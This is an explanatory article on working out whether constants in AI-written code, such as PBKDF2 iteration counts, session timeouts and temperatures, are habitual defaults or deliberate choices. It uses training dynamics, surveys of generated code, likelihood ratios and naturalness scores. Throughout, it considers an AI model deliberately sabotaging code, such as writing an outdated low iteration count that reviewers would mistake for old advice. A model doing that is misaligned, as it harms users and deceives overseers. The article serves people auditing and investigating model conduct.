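# Telling conventional defaults from deliberate choices in AI-written code

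## Where the constants in AI-written code come from

A language model writing software has to supply many values its user never mentioned, such as how long to wait for a server, how often to retry and how large a file to accept. Programmers call a value fixed in the code a constant. Constants include thresholds, sizes, seeds, timeouts and library parameters. Many repeat what programmers usually write. Some meet a need of the task, and a model could also pick one to serve a goal the user did not set. The finished code rarely shows why the model used a particular value, because each of these reasons can lead to the same one.

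### A password hash with 100,000 iterations

Suppose a developer asks a model for a function that stores user passwords, and the answer contains this line of Python:

```python
digest = hashlib.pbkdf2_hmac("sha256", password, salt, 100_000)
```

PBKDF2 (Password-Based Key Derivation Function 2) turns a password into a string of bytes, called the digest, that nobody can feasibly reverse. The website stores the digest and discards the password. The salt is a random value, different for each user, so that two people with the same password get different digests. The last argument is the iteration count, which sets how many times the function repeats its inner step, each time using the previous round's output. The server runs these rounds once per login, while a thief who has stolen the digests must run them for every guess. The computing time grows in proportion to the count, so moving from 100,000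 to 600,000 makes a login take six times as long to compute and leaves the thief, on the same hardware, with a sixth as many guesses in the same time.

The recommended iteration count has risen a great deal since 2000. The standard of September 2000 recommended 1,000, and by 2015 OWASP, a non-profit security project whose "cheat sheets" many developers follow, recommended 10,000, according to SandboxAQ's *Password-based Key Derivation*. OWASP's 2021 cheat sheet recommended 310,000. The figure was 600,000 by May 2023, according to SandboxAQ, and was still 600,000 in November 2026, according to Gupta's *The Complete Guide to Password Hashing*. *Best practices for SASL password hashing and storage* (Whited, 2026), a draft internet standard, sets the same minimum. The Python documentation's *hashlib* page suggested at least 100,000 iterations of SHA-256 as of 2013, and its sample line passed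 that number. Volochii and Smith (2022), in *bpo-42982*, changed the advice in January 2022 to "hundreds of thousands", because the old figure was "too big for some applications and woefully small for others". The sample line in the current Python documentation passes 500,000, with a comment that marks the value as specific to the application.

So 100,000 was generous in 2015 and is a sixth of OWASP's minimum today. Why would a model write it now?

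Habit is one possible source of the number. It stood for years in the official documentation, and OWASP itself repeated it. Version 4.0.3 of its verification standard, which Cornucopia's *Credential Storage* reproduces, specifies "typically at least 100,000 iterations".

The number could also come from a latency budget, a limit on how long a login may take. A sample on chosenplaintext.ca (2015), based on real password code, has a comment beside the 100,000 that puts the running time at about 100 milliseconds. The documentation of Beaker, a Python library for web sessions, reports the same time for the same count on a 2.7 GHz Intel i7. A programmer who measured running times on such a machine and aimed for 100 milliseconds would therefore have arrived at the conventional figure. Low counts can also be right today. Whited considers a quarter of a second acceptable for a login, but allows a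 much lower work factor for tokens that a server generates many times a second.

The model may instead have written a low count to make the passwords easier to crack, though the gain would be modest. Sc00bz, a contributor to OWASP's advice, explained in *Password_Storage_Cheat_Sheet* (2021) that the minimums are meant to hold an attacker below 10,000 guesses per second on one graphics card. The minimum at the time was 310,000, so a count of 100,000 would let the same card make about three times as many guesses. The sabotage would also be hard to recognize, because anyone who noticed the number would take it for old advice.

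### How a language model arrives at a number

A language model produces text one token at a time. A token is a short piece of text from a fixed vocabulary, such as a word, a bracket or a few digits. The model takes in everything so far (the request, any files in view, the code already written) and computes a probability for every token that could come next. The surrounding software draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again. For a prompt p and an answer made of tokens x₁ to xₙ, the probability of the whole answer is a product of these steps:

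P(x₁, …, xₙ | p) = P(x₁ | p) × P(x₂ | p, x₁) × … × P(xₙ | p, x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

When the model reaches the last argument of `pbkdf2_hmac`, the context already contains the function's name, the hash algorithm and the salt, and the model is likely to assign most of the probability to a few familiar iteration counts. It can write the line without comparing 100,000 with 600,000, though it may compare them inside the network's computation or in the written reasoning that many models produce before they answer.

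Developers shape these probabilities in stages. In pretraining, they show the network a huge amount of text and code and adjust it to give each actual next token a higher probability. A model scores best when its probabilities match the frequencies in the data in each context, so common values become likely values, and old code counts as much as new code unless the developers filter it. Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2024), in *An Investigation into Misuse of Java Security APIs by Large Language Models*, found signs of this when they tested GPT-4 on 48 Java security tasks in September 2023. Most of its working programs for fingerprint login used an interface that Google had deprecated in 2018, three years before the model's training data ended. About 62% of its programs for Java's main cryptography library misused the library, close to the 64% that an earlier study had found in GitHub projects.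 This match is only suggestive, because one figure counts programs and the other counts individual uses within projects, and two averages can agree for unrelated reasons.

In the next stage, instruction tuning, developers train the model on requests paired with good answers. This teaches it to reply helpfully and also passes on the constants in those answers. If the examples use 600,000 iterations for PBKDF2, the model may become more likely to use that number. If they include no password code, it will probably keep using the number it learned in pretraining.

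In reinforcement learning the model writes answers, a grader scores them (often by running tests), and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A common version subtracts a penalty for drifting away from the earlier model. Write π₀ for the earlier model's probabilities, r for the score and β for the strength of the penalty. The ideal end point of training is then

π(y | p) = π₀(y | p) × exp(r(p, y) / β) / Z(p)

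where y is an answer and Z(p) only makes the probabilities add up to one. Take two programs that differ in nothing but the iteration count. If both pass the tests, their scores are equal, the exponential terms cancel, and the ratio between the two probabilities stays what it was under π₀. A preference that no grader touches survives. If the grader rewards fast test runs, however, the lower count scores better and the model drifts toward it, though nobody wanted weaker passwords. Real training only approximates this end point, and an update made for one reason can shift unrelated values too.

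A model can also get a value from outside its training. The number may appear in the prompt or a neighbouring file, and a model that can run code can time the function and set the count based on the result.

### Origin and reason

In *AssumptionMiner*, Wu (2026) defines an implicit assumption as a choice that the prompt does not state but the code acts on, where at least one alternative would also satisfy the prompt but make the code behave differently. The iteration count qualifies, because 100,000 and 600,000 rounds give different digests. Wu's benchmark lists 676 such assumptions in 180 short programs, with at least two in every program. GPT-4o drafted the list, but two developers who checked 111 entries agreed that 110 were valid. A search of the programs' comments and documentation strings recovered fewer than a fifth of the listed assumptions, even with lenient scoring.

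The definition picks out values that could have been otherwise. It leaves open two further questions about each, which are easy to run together.

A constant's origin is the source of its value, which may be a convention in similar code, a library's own default, the task's specification, a computation or sweep (trying a range of values and keeping the best), or an arbitrary pick. DevTut's *Security and Cryptography* tutorial has several of these within a dozen lines. It sets one size to 16 because the AES cipher requires it, and any other value would break the encryption. It also sets the salt length to 16, with the comment "This size is arbitrary", and a 20-byte salt would do no harm. It computes the output length by adding two other constants, and passes the literal 100000 to PBKDF2 without a comment. The salt length may not be entirely arbitrary, since 16 bytes is also the length that Python's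 maintainers suggest.

A library default can take effect without appearing in the code. When a Java programmer asks for AES encryption without naming a mode, the library uses ECB, which turns identical blocks of data into identical blocks of ciphertext and so leaks patterns. Mousavi and colleagues suggest that this default partly explains why GPT-4 used ECB in many programs.

The reason for a constant is the purpose its value serves, which may be the user's purpose, some other purpose, or none. Any origin can occur with any reason, as the possible histories of the same 100,000 show.

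| How the 100,000 got there | Origin | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The model writes the count that usually follows in similar code | Convention | None |
| The user asks for digests that match an older system's | Specification | The user's |
| The model times the function and stops at the login budget | Computation | The user's |
| The model starts from the usual count, compares 600,000, and stays because the user's device is slow | Convention | The user's |
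| The model finds that 600,000 is the current advice and writes the old figure so that stolen digests are easier to crack | Convention | Another purpose |

A conventional default is a value that the model writes because it is usual in similar code, without regard to this task's needs. An inherited default takes effect when the code leaves out a parameter and the library supplies its own value. A deliberate choice depends on a purpose, so a different purpose would have led to a different value. Philosophers and computer scientists have formalized this idea in definitions of intention. A kept default is a conventional value that someone weighed against alternatives and kept for a reason.

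Python's documentation kept suggesting 100,000 iterations for `pbkdf2_hmac` for a year while people argued about raising the number. Volochii (2021), in *Update suggested number of iterations for pbkdf2_hmac()*, reported that the advice was out of date and proposed 250,000, since the web framework Django was moving to 260,000 and then 320,000. In the same discussion, illia-v (2021) quoted a reply that argued for keeping the old number because a factor of 2.5 would add little security and might noticeably slow down logins. King (2022) answered that logins are too rare for the delay to matter and that another framework, Werkzeug, already used 260,000 without complaints. Gaynor (2022) added that the right value depends on context that documentation writers don't have. Anyone who copied the sample line during that year got the number without the arguments for and against it.

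Copying a constant can be a deliberate choice. In *Password hashing in Python with pbkdf2*, Willison wanted very secure defaults without extra dependencies, so he followed Django in using 260,000 iterations.

The harm a constant does is poor evidence of why it was chosen, because honest mistakes cause harm too. The code printed by chosenplaintext.ca asks for 32 bytes of output but uses a library that defaults to the SHA-1 hash. SHA-1 yields only 20 bytes, so PBKDF2 runs all 100,000 rounds a second time to produce the remaining 12. An attacker can check a guess against the first 20 bytes and skip the second run. The server thus does twice the attacker's work per password, and half of its hashing time adds no protection. The programmer had noted in a comment how much computation the round count requires, but the weakness came from an inherited default that the programmer apparently overlooked.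 Sc00bz found the same flaw in the default settings of Spring Security, a widely used Java framework, which suggests the mistake is easy to make.

### Weighing the evidence

Evidence about a constant is useful to the extent that one explanation makes it more probable than another does. The likelihood ratio expresses this as a number, by dividing the probability of the evidence if the model chose the value for a purpose by its probability if the model followed convention:

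likelihood ratio = P(evidence | chosen for a purpose) / P(evidence | convention)

A ratio above 1 is evidence of a deliberate choice, and a ratio below 1 is evidence of a conventional default. A ratio of 1 means the evidence doesn't help tell them apart, however striking it looks. To use the ratio, a reviewer multiplies it by their prior odds of a deliberate choice. For sabotage, those odds depend on how often models commit it.

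In an invented example, a model following convention writes 100,000 in half of its answers, and a model choosing the count for a purpose writes it in a tenth. The likelihood ratio of a deliberate choice to convention is then 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2, so even odds become five to one for convention. If the value is instead 87,000, which convention produces once in 10,000 answers and deliberate choice once in 200, the ratio is 0.005 / 0.0001 = 50, and even odds become 50 to one for a deliberate choice.

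A comment such as "about 100 ms" is weaker evidence of a latency budget than it seems. Published code has the same comment next to the same number, so a model that reproduces the number as a conventional default may reproduce the comment too. That makes the comment more probable if the number is a default, which moves the likelihood ratio for a deliberate choice closer to 1.

"Chosen for a purpose" also covers both the user's purpose and a hostile one. The odd 87,000 is good evidence that something determined the value, but that may well have been an innocent timing test. Separating the two purposes takes another ratio, with the hostile purpose on top and the user's purpose below. A reviewer can multiply the ratios of several clues only when the clues are independent under each explanation, and a comment and a change summary that one model wrote in one session are not. With these cautions,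 the ratio applies to every kind of evidence on the question, including surveys of generated code, repeated sampling, a model's stated reasons, and audits with planted flaws.

### Who needs the answer

A code reviewer often doesn't need to know why a constant was chosen. If the server can handle 600,000 iterations, the reviewer can change the number without asking where the old one came from. Knowing the origin still helps the reviewer decide what to check. A value chosen by habit has to be checked against the task, while for a measured value it is enough to check the measurement.

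Knowing where a constant came from helps a security auditor, who is responsible for the whole system, decide what else to inspect. If the model chose 100,000 by convention, the same count probably appears wherever it wrote similar code, and a text search will find it. If the code inherits a library's default, the number isn't in the code to be found, so the auditor also has to read the library's documentation. If someone lowered the count on purpose, the auditor has reason to review that person's other changes.

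An investigator of a model's conduct needs to know why the model chose a constant. Sabotage is work that a model makes worse on purpose, against the wishes of the people it works for, and correcting the constant doesn't show whether sabotage occurred. The remedy also depends on the reason. A line in the prompt or newer training examples may fix an outdated habit, but if a model weakened one password function on purpose, its developers have reason to recheck everything else it wrote.

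## Surveys of the values that models write

An insecure setting in AI-written code can look like sabotage until one knows how often models write the same setting in ordinary work. Researchers measure this by giving models a set of programming tasks, collecting the answers and counting what is in them. The resulting frequency limits how strongly the setting can count against a model. Let f be the share of ordinary answers that contain it. A saboteur can write the setting at most every time, so the top of the likelihood ratio is at most 1:

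P(value | sabotage) / P(value | ordinary work) ≤ 1 / f

If half of ordinary answers contain a setting, finding it can at most double the odds that the code was sabotaged. If nine in ten contain it, the odds can rise by at most a ninth. Finding a rare value can raise the odds much more, but it may not, because a saboteur may be unlikely to choose that value too.

### Security settings

*Security of LLM-generated Code* (Morkonda, Selim and Assal, 2026) tested seven tools on 81 Python tasks and found 995 vulnerabilities in the 567 answers. Of these, 381 (38.3%) were information exposure, in which a program reveals data or internal details to people who should not see them. In 69% of the exposure cases, the program started Flask, a Python framework for web applications, in debug mode. Debug mode provides a browser console that can inspect the application and run any code, and on a public server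 strangers may get access to it. In another 29% of the cases, the program exposed raw error messages, which can reveal database commands and the structure of the application.

These percentages imply about 263 cases of debug mode. None came from Amazon's CodeWhisperer, so the other six tools produced more than one case for every two answers. Since f is roughly a half, the ceiling is about 2. The ceiling is lower for web applications alone, because some answers did not use Flask.

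Convention explains the pattern well. Debug mode is useful to anyone trying out a new program, and a developer who asks for a short example will probably run it on their own machine first. Each task was meant to bring out one of 12 kinds of weakness, but most of the exposure cases appeared in answers to tasks aimed at a different kind, as one would expect if models turn on debug mode whatever the task. Morkonda and colleagues suspect that Amazon had restricted CodeWhisperer to the non-debug mode. If so, debug mode in CodeWhisperer's code would have been unusual enough to ask about.

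The rates probably overstate how often weaknesses appear in everyday work, since the tasks were meant to provoke them. They also describe models that are well out of date, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet.

Newer models tend instead to leave the value out of password code. For *The Illusion of Secure LLM Code* (2026), Singh, Mahajan and colleagues asked five coding assistants for a small web application with a login page, using four prompts that ranged from a bare request to detailed security guidance. The assistants ran on models such as GPT-5.3, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which have since had successors. Only two of the 20 programs set an explicit work factor, such as PBKDF2's iteration count, and both came from GitHub Copilot running Sonnet 4.6.

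A lack of guidance explains only part of this. Ten of the programs came from prompts that asked for a salted hash "with a work factor", and eight of those ten still named no value. Those eight may still have met the request, because a library can supply the work factor. Under the bare request, three of the five assistants called a password helper from Werkzeug, the library whose 260,000 iterations came up in the argument over Python's documentation. The helper supplies a work factor, but a reviewer has to find out which version of Werkzeug is installed to know its value.

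It can be hard to tell whether the session timeouts in the same programs come from convention or from a reading of the specification. The guidance included an inactivity limit of one hour for one security level and 15 minutes for another. When the prompt included this guidance, four of the five assistants set an inactivity timeout. One set it to 15 minutes and three set it to 30, which is not in the guidance. Sonnet 4.6 had also written 30 minutes when the prompt asked only for a "secure" system. Since 30 minutes satisfies the one-hour limit, it could be a conventional default or a deliberately stricter choice. Each assistant also wrote only one program per prompt, so another run might have produced different values.

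Mousavi and colleagues asked GPT-4 for 30 answers to each of their Java tasks, and 69 of the resulting programs used a suitable library to derive a key from a password. Three of the 69 used fewer than 1,000 iterations, the minimum needed to pass. That minimum was lenient for September 2023, when OWASP already recommended 600,000.

The table gives the ceiling for this and some other weak settings.

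| Weak setting | Programs that had it | Ceiling on the likelihood ratio | Survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECB mode for encryption | 86 of 89 | 1.03 | Mousavi and colleagues |
| No explicit work factor | 18 of 20 | 1.1 | Singh and colleagues |
| Predictable salt | 57 of 69 | 1.2 | Mousavi and colleagues |
| Public-key pair too short | 65 of 168 | 2.6 | Mousavi and colleagues |
| Fewer than 1,000 iterations | 3 of 69 | 23 | Mousavi and colleagues |

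ECB mode is harmful, but it is almost no evidence of sabotage because GPT-4 wrote it nearly every time. An iteration count of 500 from the same model would have been a better reason for suspicion, though how much better is uncertain. GPT-4 wrote that count in 3 of 69 cases, which is compatible with a true rate from about 1.5% to 12%. Even if a saboteur always chose 500, the count would therefore be between 8 and 67 times as likely under sabotage as by default.

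### Values that the code leaves out

Inherited defaults are harder to count. The best figures come from programs that send requests to a language model, where developers often leave out the temperature. This parameter controls how much chance enters the model's choice of tokens. At temperature T, the probability P(x) of a token becomes

P_T(x) = P(x)^(1/T) / Σ P(y)^(1/T)

where the sum runs over all the tokens that could come next. If two tokens have probabilities of 80% and 20%, a temperature of 0.5 changes them to 94% and 6%, while a temperature of 2 changes them to 67% and 33%. A program that needs repeatable answers therefore wants a low temperature. If it sets none, it gets the provider's default, which differs from one provider to another and can change without any edit to the program.

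Mahmoudi, Chenail-Larcher and colleagues (2025), in *Specification and Detection of LLM Code Smells*, scanned 200 open-source Python projects for code smells, which are poor practices that are not outright bugs. The scanner flagged calls to language models with no explicit temperature in 73 projects (36.5%), and calls that left limits such as the timeout, number of retries or answer length unset in 76. Mahmoudi and colleagues describe the code as human-written, so the figures are a baseline for what people do, although recently updated projects may well contain some AI-written code. They link the missing temperatures to developers' common practice of relying on a framework's defaults while building a prototype and never revisiting them.

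The baseline is rough, partly because it counts projects with at least one such call, and a large project has more chances to contain one. The scanner also makes mistakes. In *LLM Code Smells*, Chenail-Larcher, Mahmoudi and colleagues (2026) tested a later version against 381 files labeled by hand. It found 33 of the 48 real cases of a missing temperature and raised nine false alarms. Many of its errors occurred because it reads one file at a time. A project may set the temperature once in a shared module, so calls in other files look as if they have none, which can mislead a human reviewer too.

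A missing value can also be deliberate. Some of OpenAI's reasoning models no longer accept a temperature, and Chenail-Larcher and colleagues advise against setting one when the program already controls randomness through another parameter. A reviewer would have to check which model the program calls and what else it sets before treating the omission as a habit.

Frequencies in human-written code are not a direct substitute for f. A model that learned from such projects will plausibly omit the temperature too, but training after pretraining may have changed how often it does so, and only a count of AI-written calls would show the actual rate.

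### Machine-learning code

Programs that train neural networks use hyperparameters, which are settings fixed before training begins. One of these is the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the network. In *Optuna vs Code Llama*, Kochnev, Goodarzi and colleagues (2025) asked Code Llama, an early open model for programming, to suggest hyperparameters for a range of networks. The most common learning rate in its answers was 0.01, a standard starting point in the field. This supports the idea of a conventional default, but Kochnev and colleagues do not report what share of the answers used 0.01, and only 1,006 of the 2,980 responses were usable. Code Llama is also long superseded, and a model asked directly for hyperparameters may give different values than it would when asked for a whole program.

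Code Llama frequently suggested a batch size of 0, with which no network can train. The value fits no convention and serves no purpose, hostile or otherwise. A weak model can evidently produce odd constants by mistake, and a reviewer has to consider that possibility before concluding that one was chosen for a purpose.

Kochnev and colleagues then trained the model further on thousands of measured results. Its suggestions became about as good as those of Optuna, a program that searches for hyperparameters by testing them. A learning rate of 0.01 from the retrained model would be based on measurements, but it would look the same as a 0.01 from the original model.

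A larger and more recent set of programs shows how uniform a convention can be. Zhu and Ler (2026), in *LLM-Driven Performance-Space Augmentation for Meta-learning-Based Algorithm Selection*, had a language model write Python functions that generate artificial datasets of a specified difficulty for two simple prediction methods. In the run they analysed in detail, 484 functions met their targets. All 484 drew random numbers through `np.random.RandomState`, an older interface of the numerical library NumPy, rather than `default_rng`, which NumPy's developers recommend for new code.

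The prompt explains part of this. It required a function that takes a seed (a number that fixes the sequence of random draws) and returns the same data whenever the seed is the same. It also restricted the code to NumPy and forbade imports. These requirements explain why every function used a seeded generator, but not the choice of the older interface, since the newer one meets them too. Habit is the most likely explanation. But NumPy's developers have frozen the older interface so that a given seed keeps producing the same numbers in later versions. This is a good reason to use it, and a model that chose it for this reason would have written the same line.

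Other values in these functions did follow the task. When the target favoured k-nearest neighbours over linear regression as the prediction method, the functions added few irrelevant columns to the data. When it favoured linear regression, they typically added 20 to 70, and occasionally more than 300. Most of the functions reached their final numbers by a sweep, trying a small grid of candidates and returning the dataset that scored closest to the target. One of them tried sample sizes of 180, 220 and 260. The final size was selected by measurement, but the model had chosen the three candidates itself, without being asked for those values.

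The 484 functions are weaker evidence than 484 separate projects would be. The model wrote them all in response to the same general prompt, and many are revisions of earlier attempts that missed their target, usually with most of the code unchanged.

### From a frequency to a single line

The relevant rate for a suspicious line comes from the same model, the same kind of task and a similar prompt. In the authentication survey, assistants frequently left out any limit on repeated login attempts after a bare request, and did better when given the security guidance. A missing limit is therefore unremarkable after the bare request and more surprising after the detailed one, and an average over both would give the wrong ceiling for either. Similarly, GPT-4's near-certain use of ECB mode is weak evidence about a model released three years later, which may have learned from different examples. If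 the current model rarely writes ECB, the ceiling for it is much higher than 1.03.

In ordinary work, a model may be able to produce a better value and still write the usual one until something in the prompt calls for the better one. Showing that it could have produced a better value therefore doesn't prove that it wrote the worse one on purpose. Mousavi and colleagues found that some of GPT-4's answers included code that used MD5, a broken hash function, next to text that recommended SHA-256 as more secure. IBM's watsonx wrote a seven-line function that passed a user's input straight to the operating system, but it produced 36 lines with proper checks when Morkonda and colleagues explicitly asked it to "validate and sanitize the input". The assistants that Singh and colleagues tested could also add many missing protections once they had to compare their own code with the guidance.

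A common value does not show that a model is innocent either, because a saboteur trying to avoid notice has good reason to pick one. The likelihood ratio would then be near its maximum, close to 1, and any other grounds for suspicion would remain.

The surveys also assume, without testing it, that the models had no hidden aim when they wrote the code. If one model habitually weakened its programs on purpose, a survey of that model alone would record the weakness as its convention. Comparing models from different developers makes this mistake less likely. Six of the seven tools that Morkonda and colleagues compared switched on Flask's debug mode, and it is a far simpler explanation that they all picked up the habit from public code than that they all had the same hidden aim.

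## Code naturalness and how predictable a value is

A reviewer could use a statistical model of code to score every constant in a program by how unusual it is, including settings that no survey has counted, because the model gives a probability for any value in any position. The idea comes from research on naturalness, which is how predictable code is to a model trained on other code.

### The naturalness hypothesis

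Hindle, Barr and colleagues (2012), in *On the Naturalness of Software*, proposed that programming languages allow great variety but that the programs people really write are mostly simple and repetitive, so statistics can predict them much as they predict English. They tested this with n-gram models, which estimate the next token from the few tokens before it by counting sequences in a body of training code. With three tokens of context, the estimate is

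p(a₄ | a₁a₂a₃) = count(a₁a₂a₃a₄) / count(a₁a₂a₃ followed by any token)

A correction called smoothing reserves some probability for sequences that never occur in the training code. Without it, a single new sequence would get a probability of zero and make the whole text infinitely surprising.

Cross-entropy turns these probabilities into a measure of predictability:

H_M(s) = −(1/n) × Σ log₂ p_M(aᵢ | a₁, …, aᵢ₋₁)

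Here s is a piece of code, n is the number of tokens in it, aᵢ is its i-th token, and p_M is the probability model M gives that token based on the tokens before it. The sum runs over all n tokens, and the result is in bits per token. A lower number means more predictable code. At 1 bit, the next token is on average as uncertain as a choice between two equally likely options, and at 3 bits it is as uncertain as a choice between eight.

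Hindle and colleagues compared ten Java projects, including Ant and Lucene, with two standard collections of English text. They removed the comments from the code, trained each model on 90% of a collection and tested how well it predicted the other 10%, over ten different splits. For English, the average uncertainty about each word was about 10 bits when the model used only the frequencies of single words, and just under 8 bits when it used sequences of ten words. The Java projects were much lower, in some cases under 2 bits. Eight bits is equivalent to choosing among 256 equally likely options, and two bits to choosing among four. Sequences longer than three or four tokens improved the predictions very little.

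Hindle and colleagues checked whether Java's strict grammar alone could explain this result by training a model on each project and testing it on the other nine. Each project's own model predicted its code better than any other project's model did, so each project had regularities that the language does not impose.

Grammar still accounts for much of the gap with English. For example, a model can easily predict the semicolon at the end of a line. In *Natural Software Revisited*, Rahman, Palani and Rigby (2019) removed separators, operators and keywords from code and found that what remained was only slightly more repetitive than English. A summary of the study, *Is Code Really More 'Natural' Than English?*, reports that Java without these tokens is about 10 to 20% more repetitive than technical English from the programmers' forum Stack Overflow. Numbers are among the tokens that remain, and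 a line that is predictable on average may still contain an unusual number because the brackets and commas around it are easy to predict.

Calls to Java's standard library stayed highly predictable in the same study. Many constants are arguments to such calls, so conventions are plausibly strong for those constants too, but Rahman and colleagues measured library use and did not separately analyze the numbers passed to it.

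### Surprising lines and bugs

If most code follows convention, mistakes might stand out as unusual. Ray, Hellendoorn and colleagues (2015) tested this in *On the "Naturalness" of Buggy Code*, using 8,296 bug fixes from ten Java projects. They treated the lines that each fix deleted as buggy and compared their cross-entropy with that of other lines. For fixes that deleted at most two lines, the buggy lines scored about 1.7 bits higher. Across all the fixes, which deleted up to 30 lines, the difference was about 0.8 bits, perhaps because a large fix also removes many harmless lines.

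Buggy lines and other lines overlap heavily in how surprising they are. Ray and colleagues report an effect size (the difference between the averages divided by the standard deviation) of 0.56 for the smallest fixes and 0.26 for all fixes. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, a random buggy line is more surprising than a random other line about 65% of the time for the smallest fixes and 57% for all fixes, compared with 50% by chance. Buggy lines are also rare, with 88,058 in the data against 58 million unchanged lines, so most lines with a high score are correct.

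A stronger model did not widen the gap between buggy lines and other lines. *Exploring the Naturalness of Buggy Code with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Lanchantin and Gao, 2018) repeated the test on one project, Elasticsearch, with a neural network that predicts one character at a time. Buggy lines averaged 1.65 and other lines 1.59. The network classified lines slightly better than the n-gram model.

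Examples from Ray and colleagues show how a score can help or mislead. In Facebook's software kit for Android, a programmer reset a variable to `null`, a value that rarely appeared in that position. The line scored 6.07 bits, and the corrected line, which followed a pattern already in the file, scored 1.95. In another project, a programmer copied a check on `maxChunkSize` into a place that needed `maxHeaderSize`. The copied line was unsurprising because the same text already existed elsewhere, and the fix raised its score by 5.75 bits. A correct logging statement scored high only because it was new to the project.

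### The surprisal of a single value

For a constant, the useful quantity is the score of the value alone. The surprisal of a value v is

S(v) = −log₂ P(v | context)

where the context is whatever the model takes into account, such as the function's name and the arguments before the number. The probabilities below are invented for the iteration count in the `pbkdf2_hmac` line.

| Iteration count | Invented probability | Surprisal | Ceiling on the likelihood ratio |
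|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.5 | 1 bit | 2 |
| 600,000 | 0.2 | 2.3 bits | 5 |
| 87,000 | 0.001 | about 10 bits | 1,000 |

The last column is the ceiling 1/f from the surveys, with the probability in place of f. Surprisal expresses the same ceiling on a logarithmic scale, so each extra bit doubles the ceiling. The ceiling holds only if the probabilities describe what the same AI model writes in ordinary work, and probabilities from a collection of human code may not. The actual ratio also depends on how likely the value is if the model chose it for a purpose. If a purpose could have led to any of a thousand counts with equal probability, then 87,000 also has a probability of about 1 in 1,000 under that explanation, and its 10 bits of surprisal are not evidence of a deliberate choice.

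High surprisal can also be normal for a position. Suppose the remaining 30% in the example consists of 300 rare counts, each with a probability of 0.001. Each has a surprisal of 10 bits, so a reviewer who investigated every 10-bit count would stop at three in ten password functions. The average surprisal in this position, weighted by probability, is about 4 bits, so 87,000 is 6 bits above average. A port number chosen at random from 1,024 equally likely values also has a surprisal of 10 bits, but that is the average for its position.

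### Spelling, tokens and placeholders

The same number can have several spellings. Python accepts `100000`, `100_000` and `10**5`, and a model that counts tokens treats them as different texts. If the plain spelling has a probability of 0.3 and the one with an underscore has 0.2, their surprisals are 1.7 and 2.3 bits. Together, the two spellings have a probability of 0.5, which gives a surprisal of 1 bit. Scoring the value rather than its spelling requires adding the probabilities of all its spellings first.

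Large language models often split a number into several tokens. If the tokens `100`, `_` and `000` have probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9, the whole number has a probability of about 0.5, and the tokens' surprisals add up to about 1 bit. Averaging over tokens, as cross-entropy does, gives a third of a bit and makes a long number look more ordinary than a short one with the same probability. The calculation should also include the token after the number. Otherwise the score for `100` covers every number that starts with those digits.

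Khanfir, Jimenez and colleagues (2022) explain in *CODEBERT-NT* that n-gram models commonly replace every token that occurs fewer than a set number of times with one placeholder for unknown words. If 87,000 and 93,417 are both below that limit, they get the same score in a given position, and the score reflects how often any rare token appears there.

Some studies deliberately remove numbers from code. Chauhan and Nur (2026), in *UCSC-NLP at SemEval-2026 Task 13*, trained a detector of AI-written code partly on copies in which a generic token replaced every number, so that the detector would rely less on surface details. In those copies, a password function with 100,000 iterations is identical to one with 600,000. A reviewer has to check that a constant was still in the text before using a published naturalness score as evidence about it.

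### The choice of reference

A value's predictability score depends on the code used to calculate it. In a large public collection, the predictable iteration count is the one that many programmers have used. The age of the collection also matters, because in one that ends before 2021, 600,000 would look odd and 100,000 normal, although current advice favours the higher number.

The project's own code can reverse the order. Ray and colleagues combined a model of many files with a second model, called a cache, built from the file under examination:

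P(v) = γ/(γ + c) × P_global(v) + c/(γ + c) × P_cache(v)

Here c is how often the preceding tokens have occurred in the file, and γ sets how much local evidence it takes to outweigh the global model. Suppose γ is 1 and the file contains four other calls to the password function, all with 600,000 iterations. With the invented global probabilities from the table, 100,000 has probability 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.1, or 3.3 bits, while 600,000 has probability 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.84, or about 0.25 bits. So 100,000 is more surprising in this file, even though it is more common globally. That is a good reason to ask about it, though the line may have come from a public example that nobody adapted.

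A neural model can use much more context, including the names and comments in the rest of the file. Khanfir and colleagues hid one piece of code at a time and had CodeBERT, which was trained on public code, fill the gap from the text on both sides. On 2,510 buggy versions of 40 Java projects, this method ranked buggy lines slightly better than n-gram models trained on each project's own code. One of their measures was the model's confidence in its best guess, whether or not the guess matched the original. For a constant, this measures how predictable the position is, regardless of the value there.

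More context can also hide a problem. For example, a copied comment about running time makes the number beside it more predictable to such a model, even if nobody measured the time.

A neural model's training data is also usually unknown and may include the file under review, so a line's score can be low because the model has memorized it. The reference closest to the reviewer's question is the model that wrote the code, and sampling it repeatedly can estimate its distribution of answers.

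### Human and AI code compared

AI-written code might be more uniform than human code, which would make its odd values easier to notice. Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026) tested the predictability of AI code in *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, using 787,562 human-written functions from open-source Python, Java and C projects. Three AI models each wrote a version of every function from the same description and signature. The models were DeepSeek-Coder, Qwen2.5-Coder and an OpenAI model (GPT-3.5 for Python and Java, gpt-oss-20B for C).

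They stripped the comments and trained a separate n-gram model on each author's code, counting all the humans as one author. Each model then scored held-out code by its own author and code by the others. The scores levelled off at sequences of six tokens. The table gives the scores in bits per token, with the last column converted from perplexity, which is 2 raised to the cross-entropy.

| Language | Human code, human-trained model | DeepSeek-Coder code, its own model | Human code, AI-trained models |
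|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 5.06 | 4.31 | 6.5 |
| Java | 4.33 | 3.43 | 5.5 to 5.8 |
| C | 4.61 | 3.69 | 6.6 to 7.2 |

DeepSeek-Coder's code was the most predictable in every language, but AI code was not always more predictable than human code. GPT-3.5's Python was slightly less predictable than human Python, at 5.26 bits, and Qwen's C was about as predictable as human C, at 4.59 bits. Models trained on AI code predicted human code poorly, while models trained on human code did better at predicting AI code. When Improta and colleagues grouped the human and AI sources by how well models trained on one predicted code from another, the human code separated from the AI code in all three languages.

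Part of this difference may come from the number of authors. The human functions came from more than 34,000 repositories, whose programmers had their own habits and vocabularies, while each AI collection came from one model. A single programmer's code might be as uniform as DeepSeek-Coder's.

Constants may contribute little to the gap between human and AI code. Improta and colleagues repeated the analysis after replacing all names and literal values with placeholders for their roles. Human code then had the highest cross-entropy in every language, at about 0.95 bits per token in Python, against 0.82 for GPT-3.5 and Qwen and 0.75 for DeepSeek-Coder. This remaining difference lies in the code's structure. They attribute most of the original gap to naming, but they removed names and literals in one step, so the share due to constants is unknown.

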